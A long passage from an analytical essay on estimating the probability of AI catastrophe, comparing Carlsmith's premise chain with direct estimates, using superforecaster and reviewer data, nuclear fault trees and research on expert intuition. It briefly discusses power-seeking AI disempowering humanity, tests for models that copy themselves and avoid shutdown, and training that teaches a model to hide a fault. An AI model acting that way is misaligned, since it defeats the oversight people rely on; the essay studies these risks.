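Engineers faced the same problem when they estimated the danger of nuclear power. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to trace how a series of failures could melt a reactor's core. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, it calculated the probabilities of many different accidents and combined them. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

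In March 1979, less than four years later, part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. With roughly 70 reactors running in the United States, the study's figure implied only about a 1% chance of a melt in that time. The figure fits the longer record better. US plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%.

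The worldwide record suggests that the figure was too low. The study's rate predicts one melt in the roughly 20,000 reactor-years so far, but there have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, the chance of five or more independent melts would be under half a percent. But a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima, and the chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%. The study also covered American reactor designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. An error ratio between three and five is a reasonable guess. That would be a serious error for a safety regulator, but small compared with the errors in many of the direct estimates in the experiments on quantities.

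Slovic and colleagues mainly criticise the study for setting its uncertainty ranges by a procedure that had made people overconfident in experiments. An official review in 1978 similarly concluded that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", but it couldn't say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty.

Accidents also showed what is easy to leave out of a fault tree. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A tree that treated the five cooling systems as independent would have made their joint failure look almost impossible. At Three Mile Island, poorly trained operators in a badly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and made it worse.

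The method still has a good defence. The 1978 review credited the study with great advances. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers when regulators were more concerned with the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island then began with a small leak that the operators misunderstood. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up this kind of probability analysis after that accident. NASA had relied on qualitative methods, and used probabilities more after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

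Engineers responded to disasters by making more trees. They could improve the trees because pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data, and because each accident revealed something the trees had left out. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can also look for shared causes and human error, but they have much less data for the branches, and the accident that reveals a missing route might be the catastrophe itself.

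### A split that doesn't favour either side

Soares's proposal of two chains leads to a useful check. If both sets of numbers are right, the chain for catastrophe gives a lower limit on the probability of catastrophe, and the chain for survival gives an upper limit:

product for catastrophe ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − product for survival.

Carlsmith's chain of premises gives a 5% chance of catastrophe, and Soares's illustrative chain gives a 22.5% chance of avoiding it. Together they put the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 77.5%. In the remaining 72.5% of cases, neither chain holds in full. Using only Carlsmith's chain means counting all of those cases as safe, and using only Soares's means counting them all as catastrophic.

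The forecaster then has to estimate the risk in those futures. The total is about 12% if that risk averages 10%, and about 49% if it averages 60%. It helps to divide those futures further, for example into ones where alignment is hard but people have decades to work on it, and ones where alignment is easy but competing companies skip the work. Carlsmith and Soares disagree about these cases, and neither chain covers them.

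A split therefore needs to count every possible future once, including those where a premise fails and those where the deadline passes but the danger remains. Each group of futures should have its own probability of catastrophe, even if it is close to zero.

Catastrophe and its absence need to be described in similar detail. If a list has eight routes to catastrophe and a single line for "things go fine", support theory predicts that people will give catastrophe too high a probability. The forecaster can test for this by merging some categories, waiting a while and estimating again. The eight-point difference between Soares's three-premise and six-premise estimates gives an idea of how large the effect can be.

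The line for "other" deserves more attention than it usually gets. The students and mechanics seem to have used it for whatever was left over. A forecaster could instead ask a colleague who hasn't seen the list to write down routes to catastrophe and routes to safety, then count how many the list omits. If the colleague names three serious missing routes in ten minutes, 1% for "other" is probably too low.

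## Direct and premise-based figures from the same forecasters

Soares's 77% and 69% came from two premise chains. Comparing a chain with a direct estimate requires the same person to give both, ideally without deriving one from the other. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, ran a project that came close to collecting such pairs.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom had expertise in AI, each reviewed Carlsmith's report alone. They then moved to a shared platform where they could question each other's views and revise their forecasts, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a final round and took the median of everyone's latest answers. Open Philanthropy paid for the work through a $231,000 contract.

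Carlsmith explains in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the survey included one question earlier reviewers of the report hadn't seen. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether the product of the forecaster's premise probabilities differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Both figures had to be for a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true, so routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out couldn't explain a difference.

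Carlsmith's account doesn't include the number of superforecasters who answered "higher", "lower" or "the same". A count would be hard to interpret anyway, because the question came in the last part of the survey, after respondents had assigned probabilities to the premises, and its wording revealed which bias critics suspected. Someone who had just calculated 0.5% might find it difficult to say what they would have answered beforehand.

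### Stated figures and products

Carlsmith also published each person's six premise probabilities next to their overall probability, so the two can be roughly compared. For 13 of the 21, the overall figure is the product of the premises, apart from rounding. Three others can't be compared precisely because one person wrote "less than 1%", one left a premise blank, and one gave two answers, "20% or around 0%". For the remaining five, the overall figure differs from the product.

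| Forecaster | Premises 1 to 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5%, 6% | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15%, 10% | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 91.5%, 89%, 49%, 0.054%, 29%, 78% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 60%, 95%, 50%, 50%, 20%, 98% | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20%, 99% | 16% | 12% |

Four of the five stated a higher overall probability than their premises imply, by a factor of 700 for expert 4. This doesn't prove that multiplying the premises lowered the estimates, because two of the experts may have misread a question. Expert 4 gave 5% as both the overall probability and the answer to premise 5, and expert 9 gave 15% for both. They may have treated premise 5 as asking for the whole probability that AI disempowers humanity, treated the overall question as conditional on the earlier premises,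 or simply made a slip. Expert 9's 15% can't be the probability that all six premises are true, because they gave premise 6 only 10%.

The person who wrote "20% or around 0%" had given premise 6 a probability of 20%, and the product of all their premise probabilities was 0.0002%. The two figures in their answer seem to reflect two readings of the same question.

Expert 10 gave two sets of forecasts, using different definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them. With these numbers, the average of the two products can exceed the product of the averages by a factor of only about six, so averaging doesn't fully explain the 20-fold gap. The direct estimates of the remaining two forecasters, non-experts 1 and 6, are within a factor of two of the products of their premise estimates, one above and one below.

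The 13 matches aren't good evidence that the two methods agree, because most of those people probably got their overall figure by multiplying their premise probabilities. The survey asked for an "overall probability" but didn't tell people to estimate it separately. Two of the stated figures were 0.000009% and 0.000002%, and people don't arrive at a figure like one in 50 million by intuition. An earlier reviewer, Aschenbrenner, answered the overall question in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) by listing the three premises on which he disagreed with Carlsmith and calculating the result. His six probabilities multiply to 0.52%, and he reported about 0.5%.

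### Why the group's medians don't multiply

The next table shows the median answers in both rounds.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Final round, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
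| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

In the first round, the product of the premise medians was 0.9% and the overall median was 0.3%. In the final round, the overall median was 1%, five times the product. The final-round difference looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but the first-round difference went the other way. Between the rounds, the product fell by about three-quarters while the overall median more than tripled. If these were one person's answers, the two changes would imply opposite shifts in how worried that person was.

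A group's medians can behave like this even if everyone in it multiplies correctly. Suppose three people each estimate two premises.

| Person | Premise A | Premise B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Tomas | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Wen | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 1%, but the median of the forecasters' individual products is 9%. If Wen instead answers 90% for both premises, the premise medians are both 90% and multiply to 81%, while the median product is still 9%. Taking the median of each premise separately ignores which answers came from the same person, so the product of the medians can be far too low or far too high.

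Multiplying each person's premise probabilities before taking a median avoids this problem, and the first-round answers make this possible. For the 18 people who gave a single number for their overall probability, the median product is 0.2%, close to the 0.3% median of their direct estimates. Most of the gap between 0.9% and 0.3% therefore came from multiplying medians.

Only group medians are available for the final round, and they are not enough to determine how much of the gap between 0.2% and 1% has the same cause. Some people may have given a direct estimate in the final round instead of multiplying. The additional superforecasters could also have shifted the medians even if nobody changed their mind.

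The mean of the 18 stated figures in the first round was 2.6%, but it depends heavily on two experts' answers. If experts 4 and 9 misread a question and their products are closer to what they believe, using those products in place of their stated figures lowers the mean to 1.5%.

### A direct question with a later deadline

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters directly for the probability that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The final median was 6%, compared with the 1% that the same group gave for all six of Carlsmith's premises being true by 2070.

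The 6% and the 1% are answers to different questions. The 6% assumes that AGI exists by 2070, which the group thought only 40% likely. Multiplying the two medians gives about 2.4% for AGI arriving by 2070 and people losing control of it with catastrophic results by 2200, though this is rough, like any product of medians. The 2.4% covers 130 more years than the 1% does, and includes catastrophes that don't satisfy all of Carlsmith's premises.

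A forecaster could easily believe both the 2.4% and the 1%. The 0.2% is harder to reconcile with the 2.4%, because more than nine-tenths of the risk would have to come after 2070 or from omitted routes. That is still possible because if AGI arrives in 2065, for example, only five years remain for things to go wrong before Carlsmith's deadline.

The group's AGI timelines now look too long. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, but the latest expected arrival date for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collected is 2047. Someone who now gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2070 and keeps the 6% would get a combined risk of 5.7%. The group's answers were also hard to reconcile in 2023. It gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and a 40% chance that AGI would exist. AGI is a more demanding standard, and a technology can be feasible before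 anyone builds it, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions justified such a large difference.

A different group of superforecasters, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had given a median of 0.38% for AI causing extinction by 2100. That was mostly a direct estimate, and it is lower than the 1% from people who had worked through Carlsmith's premises, even though its deadline is later. Premise-by-premise estimates are therefore not always lower than direct ones. But the tournament asked only about extinction, while Carlsmith's question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power.

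### The invited reviewers

Open Philanthropy had already collected reviews of the report from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others. Carlsmith published twelve of them, and an academic economist kept a thirteenth private. The table uses the same six premises as before.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | – | 77% | above 77% |
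| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
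| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

(Soares answered the three-premise version, with 95% for a last premise that combines disempowerment and catastrophe. Wallace's product leaves out premise 6.)

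The answers run from about 1 in 5 million to more than 3 in 4, although everyone had read the same report.

Kokotajlo gave 65% overall, but his premises multiply to only 44%. He may have departed from the product on purpose, since he had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as an objection to the report. Soares thought his own figure of 77% was too low, partly because of the same fallacy. Lifland's two figures are easier to reconcile because the second covers a broader question. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave 30% for the six premises and 35–40% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

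Among the superforecasters and invited reviewers, seven people stated a figure that clearly differs from the product of their premise probabilities, and six of them went higher. This is weak evidence for critics of premise chains, although they would have predicted it. Two of the six seem to have misread a question, averaging two forecasts affected a third person's result, and Kokotajlo and Soares already believed that chains give answers that are too low. The sixth, non-expert 1, stated 5% against a product of 2.8%.

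### Which premises cause the spread

The product of Kokotajlo's answers to the six premises is 84 times Aschenbrenner's. Dividing Kokotajlo's answer to each premise by Aschenbrenner's shows how much each one adds to that gap. The largest factors are 4.8 for premise 5 (whether the damage grows until people permanently lose power) and 3.1 for premise 1 (whether the technology arrives by 2070). The other four premises each contribute a factor of two or less.

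Thorstad's figure is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to safe systems being much harder to build and 0.5% to a permanent loss of human power. Using Carlsmith's 40% for each would raise Thorstad's product from about 1 in 5 million to 0.7%. Thorstad also gave only 20% to strong incentives to build APS systems, a premise most of the reviewers thought likely.

Splitting the question is most useful when people agree on the total for different reasons. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both said 2%. Wallace's figure is low mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. The engineer was confident that they would be feasible, but thought early warnings would probably let people prevent the damage. If both became certain of feasibility by 2070 (premise 1) and kept their other numbers, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to 2.5%.

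Similarly, almost all of Carlsmith's disagreement with the superforecasters about the total comes from his last two premises. His first four premises multiply to a 13.5% chance that AI systems seeking power will cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and the superforecasters' final medians give 10.4%. They were more pessimistic than he was about the first three premises but more optimistic about the fourth, so the differences nearly cancel. He put the chance of the damage growing into a permanent loss of human power at 40%, compared with their 5%, and the chance of that loss being an existential catastrophe at 95%, compared with their 40%.

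The 40% for premise 6 is odd, since many people would call a permanent loss of human power a catastrophe almost by definition. In the first round, the median answer was 20% among superforecasters with AI expertise and 96.5% among those without it. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics, so the two groups may have different values. Some people may also have answered without assuming the first five premises. Expert 1, for instance, gave 0.1% to both premises 5 and 6. Splitting the question shows that people disagree about premise 6, but not whether they disagree about AI, ethics, or only the meaning of the question.

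Agreement on a premise can also mislead, because two people can give it the same probability while picturing different outcomes. In his review, Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3, but he mostly had in mind "subtly misaligned" systems, such as an AI that maximises economic output and slightly neglects opera. He thought people would fight hard against anything worse and probably win, since they would have other AI systems to help them and could cut off a dangerous system's access to computers. Carlsmith replied that an AI with goals only slightly different from ours might still produce a terrible future, and that humans could lose control to a population of competing AI systems, as chimpanzees have lost it to humans.

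Where that difference appeared in Aschenbrenner's later answers depended partly on what he chose to count under premise 5. He counted mainly catastrophic losses of power, and gave the premise 20%. He wrote that if he had also counted milder losses, he would have given premise 6 less than 50%. The same belief could therefore look like a disagreement about whether AI will take power or about how bad that would be.

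### Sceptics and worried experts

Finding the premise that two people disagree about helps settle their argument only if they can find evidence about it. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One group had eleven sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The other had eleven experts who were worried about AI, recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in the effective altruism community. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the gap between these groups is weak evidence about the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

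The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. By the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments. The institute found that the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

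The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their minds. The worried group would be reassured if years of further progress produced no such abilities.

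Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of participants. This is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change one side's estimate a lot. The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harm people while seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often do little to change the other group's estimates.

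Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive explained almost none of the difference between the two groups' risk estimates. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, dividing the final estimates by these numbers gives the risk once it exists, which is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group, a gap as large as before.

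The institute traced the disagreement to four other questions:

- How long will it take AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters?
- How often will AI systems develop goals that could lead to human extinction?
- Would it still be difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone?
- How well will society respond to the danger?

The last three closely resemble Carlsmith's premises about alignment, loss of power and people's ability to correct mistakes. The first is partly about timing, which seems to matter a great deal. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI would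 end badly was therefore about when it would. The groups may still disagree about extinction, because these outcomes include more than existential catastrophe.

The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future. If long arguments always made catastrophe look unlikely, one might expect the opposite. A reader of the institute's announcement noticed a possible reason. The worried participants began the summary of their own position with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", but the sceptics left that claim out when they summarised the same position.

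## Evidence that forecasters cannot state, and how to combine the methods

The sceptics and worried experts who debated AI risk for weeks in 2023 learned to summarise each other's arguments, yet their estimates hardly changed. One possible reason is that each group relied partly on evidence that never came up in the debate. Someone who has followed AI for ten years has impressions of how companies behave under pressure, how often confident predictions fail, and which experts tend to exaggerate. These impressions can affect a probability estimate even if the person couldn't list them. Such *unstated evidence* is a good reason to take direct estimates seriously, because a premise chain has no premise that covers it.

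### The kind of world where it happens

In the 2021 forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter named Rob objected to Carlsmith's estimate of 5%. Rob said the world "just looks like the kind of world" where power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, unless something surprising prevents it. Rob argued that if this catastrophe is going to happen, years of careful study shouldn't leave somebody about 94% confident that it won't. Rob also asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to find catastrophe likely.

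Rob saw one possible answer. A person can study an urn of balls in seventeen colours for months, still be about 94% sure that the next ball won't be magenta, and then draw a magenta ball.

Carlsmith replied by first describing evidence that would raise his estimate. One example was experts as established as climate scientists, with models of similar quality, agreeing on a higher number. Another was a group of people with a record of predicting this kind of catastrophe decades ahead. He then imagined a man called Bob who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. If Bob's next prediction is right, the world looks exactly as it does now, but it is still sensible to bet against him.

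The example of Bob shows that Rob's impression counts as evidence only if a world headed for catastrophe looks different from one that isn't, and Rob can notice the difference. Another commenter suggested that if catastrophe were likely, we would also expect to see more plane crashes, a nuclear war some time after 1945, and people who were far worse at coordinating. A worried reader could answer that airlines became safe by studying crashes, which may not be possible with AI. The two would then be arguing about something they could check, rather than about one person's feeling about the world.

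Carlsmith's 2023 remark about the superforecasters who reviewed his report gives a more general reason to respect direct estimates. He wrote that much of forecasting is about how much weight to give each consideration, and less about which considerations to include. Weights are hard to argue about, but successful forecasters may have their biggest advantage in choosing them. Two people could list the same ten considerations and arrive at 2% and 20%, and a reader could not tell from their lists whose weights were better.

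This remark is hard to reconcile with one of Carlsmith's reasons for not moving his estimate far towards the superforecasters', that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him. If their skill lies in the weights they give the evidence, their written arguments will make their forecasts seem less reliable than they are. His other, stronger reason is that their record on long-range questions is less proven.

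### A gut that lags behind

A gut feeling can also leave out things a person already knows. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes expecting language models to improve quickly and still being shaken when he first used the new ones. He compares this to young men who would have agreed, before going to war, that the trenches would be horrible.

The same thing had happened with his 5% estimate. He had put a 65% chance on people developing advanced AI systems by 2070, so an overall risk of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

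Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical model. Suppose a person gives it an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If it is, they will put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But if they answer from intuition while GPT-6 is still far away, they might say 10%. Or they might split the question but still underestimate how worried they would be, giving 20% for the frightening case and 10% for the other, which comes to 18%.

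If a person's estimates are consistent, the chance that their probability of catastrophe will later rise to x times its present value can't be more than 1 in x. Someone who now says 1% must therefore be at least 90% confident that they will never reach 10%. Otherwise the average of their possible future probabilities would be above 1%, and they should already have raised their estimate. This limit applies both to direct estimates and to estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises.

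Some increases in estimated risk are predictable and don't indicate a mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. The risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, and the risk will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will probably arrive and will probably be safe should expect to become slightly more worried before they become less worried, but a jump to 50% would mean that something was wrong with the original numbers.

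Carlsmith calls it a judgement call whether people should trust the gut feeling they expect to have later. A nervous flyer knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane doors close, but that is no reason to raise the estimate today. Carlsmith tends to trust what he expects to feel later, because he will have seen more by then, including when he expects to be less afraid.

### When intuition earns trust

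Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein for showing how well it serves people such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

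Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by taking the nurses through specific cases in detail. Some cues weren't in the medical literature yet, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings held up with nurses at a second hospital and became the basis of a training programme. So unstated evidence can be real, and with enough work people can sometimes state it.

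Long-range political forecasts fail the first condition. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than newspaper readers. They conclude that the problem is the task itself, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. Experts also can't tell good intuitions from bad ones by how confident they feel, because confidence often comes from having a coherent story, and weak evidence can produce a very coherent one.

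AI risk is a mixture. The next table applies the two conditions to its main parts.

| Part of the question | Regular cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly AI improves | Fairly good, from years of trends | Within months |
| Whether a training method removes a known fault from current models | Good, from many similar experiments | Within days or weeks, but it can mislead |
| How companies and governments react to accidents and competition | Some, from smaller incidents | Slow and ambiguous |
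| Whether people could contain AI more capable than themselves | Almost none | None |
| Whether a loss of control would be permanent | None | None |

A researcher at an AI company may have excellent intuitions about the first two rows and feel just as sure about the last two. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*. Their example is professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements but little on long-term ones, and become overconfident about the long term.

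The second row has a further problem, which is that feedback can be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. His intuitions kept coming true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which infected the people he examined. An AI developer could be misled in the opposite direction. If training teaches a model to hide a fault instead of removing it, each successful test will make the developer more confident for no good reason.

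These objections to a direct estimate of AI risk are serious because much of the answer depends on the last two rows. They are just as serious for the probabilities that a premise chain needs for those rows.

### What splitting does with a hunch

Each premise probability is a direct estimate of a smaller question. Splitting the main question into premises therefore spreads unstated evidence across several estimates, and doesn't necessarily remove any of it.

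The reviews of Carlsmith's report are evidence that splitting the question into premises does not remove the influence of people's general outlooks. If it did, the products of the reviewers' premise probabilities should have been closer together than their overall opinions, but they ranged from about 1 in 5 million to 77%. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith had already doubted that people who strongly disagreed with his answer would accept his premise probabilities and object only to multiplying them. He expected most of the disagreement to be about the premises.

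Premise-by-premise estimates do lose some evidence, though. A person may sense that advanced technologies go wrong in ways nobody planned for. This is evidence about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, so it fits none of them. A sceptic may feel that elaborate predictions rarely come true. That is evidence about the whole argument, and a forecaster can only allow for it by slightly adjusting the probability of every premise, as Carlsmith did.

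Forecasters can also count the same evidence too many times. Suppose a vague unease about AI companies leads a forecaster to rate each of five premises 20% more likely than they otherwise would. The product of the five probabilities is then 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times as high. That may be right if the unease is still evidence for each premise once the earlier ones are assumed true. But by the fourth premise, the forecaster is already assuming that the companies have built dangerous systems and released them. That assumption covers most of what the unease was evidence for, so raising the probability again exaggerates the risk.

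### Formulas against overall impressions

People who estimate the parts by intuition still have to choose whether to combine them by arithmetic or in their heads. Research on hiring and university admissions offers a great deal of evidence about this choice.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 25 samples from 17 studies. In each sample, experts judged candidates using test scores, interviews and similar information, and a formula combined some or all of the same information. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

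| Outcome | Formula | Expert's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had information that the formula lacked, but they still did worse, by a wide margin for job performance. In one sample of 38 students, however, faculty ratings correlated at 0.74 with later achievement, against 0.54 for the formula. When Kuncel and colleagues used their most cautious estimates of how the formulas would do on new candidates, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed.

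A larger review that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly of medical and psychological predictions, had similar results. Formulas were more accurate than experts in 63 of 136 studies, experts were more accurate in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

The formulas do better largely because they are consistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula for each clinician, using the weights implied by that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The clinicians weighted the test results with skill, but when they departed from their usual weights, they mostly added random error.

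This is encouraging for Carlsmith's idea that good forecasters have an advantage in their weights, because it means researchers can recover weights that a person can't describe. But Goldberg needed hundreds of cases. A researcher could ask a forecaster for the risk in 200 invented futures, with different arrival dates, levels of competition and accident records, and work out the weights from the answers. That would remove noise from the forecaster's opinion, but it wouldn't show whether the opinion was right.

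A premise chain also differs from a hiring formula, which usually adds up scores and has weights that an employer can adjust after seeing how the recruits perform. A premise chain multiplies probabilities, and nobody can adjust them afterwards. If one of six equal scores is half what it should be, their sum is about 8% too low, but their product is 50% too low. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building a trustworthy formula include a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete, and AI catastrophe meets none of these three.

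### Twenty-one highway engineers

Hiring research compares a person's judgment with a formula that a statistician has tuned. People make up their own premise chains, so a fairer test compares a person's intuition with a formula that the same person made up. *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) reports such a test on 21 highway engineers. The journal version is *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987).

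Each engineer judged 40 rural roads in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. They worked first from film strips of the roads, which encouraged intuition, then from bar graphs of each road's features, which encouraged a mix of intuition and analysis. Finally, they wrote their own formula for each quality. Hammond and colleagues compared the answers on beauty with ratings by 91 citizens, those on safety with seven years of accident rates, and those on capacity with the standard calculation.

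Just over half the engineers did better with the films or the bar graphs than with their own formula when judging capacity (11 of 20) and safety (11 of 21). Only three of 21 did when judging beauty, although beauty seemed the quality least suited to a formula.

These counts make intuition look better than it was, because the formula had to beat two other methods. If all three had been equally good, the formula would have lost to at least one of the others about two-thirds of the time by chance, and it lost less often than that on all three tasks. But the engineers always wrote their formulas last, after seeing the same roads twice, so practice may have helped.

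The formulas produced both the best and the worst results. One engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and his answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the truth, the worst of the group. Correcting that error and a smaller one would have raised the correlation to 0.88, the best of the group. Another engineer wrote 0.8 instead of 0.08 as the weight for the less important safety features, and his estimates were off by an average of 44 on a scale that he had meant to run from 0 to 32. Errors big enough to ruin an engineer's whole performance were more common with formulas than with films or graphs. But even after Hammond and colleagues allowed for mistakes, many engineers' formulas still did worse than one of the other methods, so these errors weren't the only reason that formulas lost.

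The superforecaster who gave an overall risk of 5%, but whose premise estimates multiplied to 0.007%, may have made a mistake of this kind, and no one could have spotted it from either figure alone. An engineer would also have noticed the minus sign if he had compared his formula's answer for one familiar road with his own impression of that road.

Hammond and colleagues could check judgements about roads against accident records, and employers can see how their recruits turn out. Nobody can check estimates of p(doom) this way, so these studies support combining judgements by arithmetic in general, but they do not show that any particular chain of premises about AI gives a better estimate than its author's hunch.

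### Judging the parts before the whole

In the 1950s Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. According to Kahneman and Klein, he had a powerful sense of knowing each candidate, and it didn't weaken when statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless.

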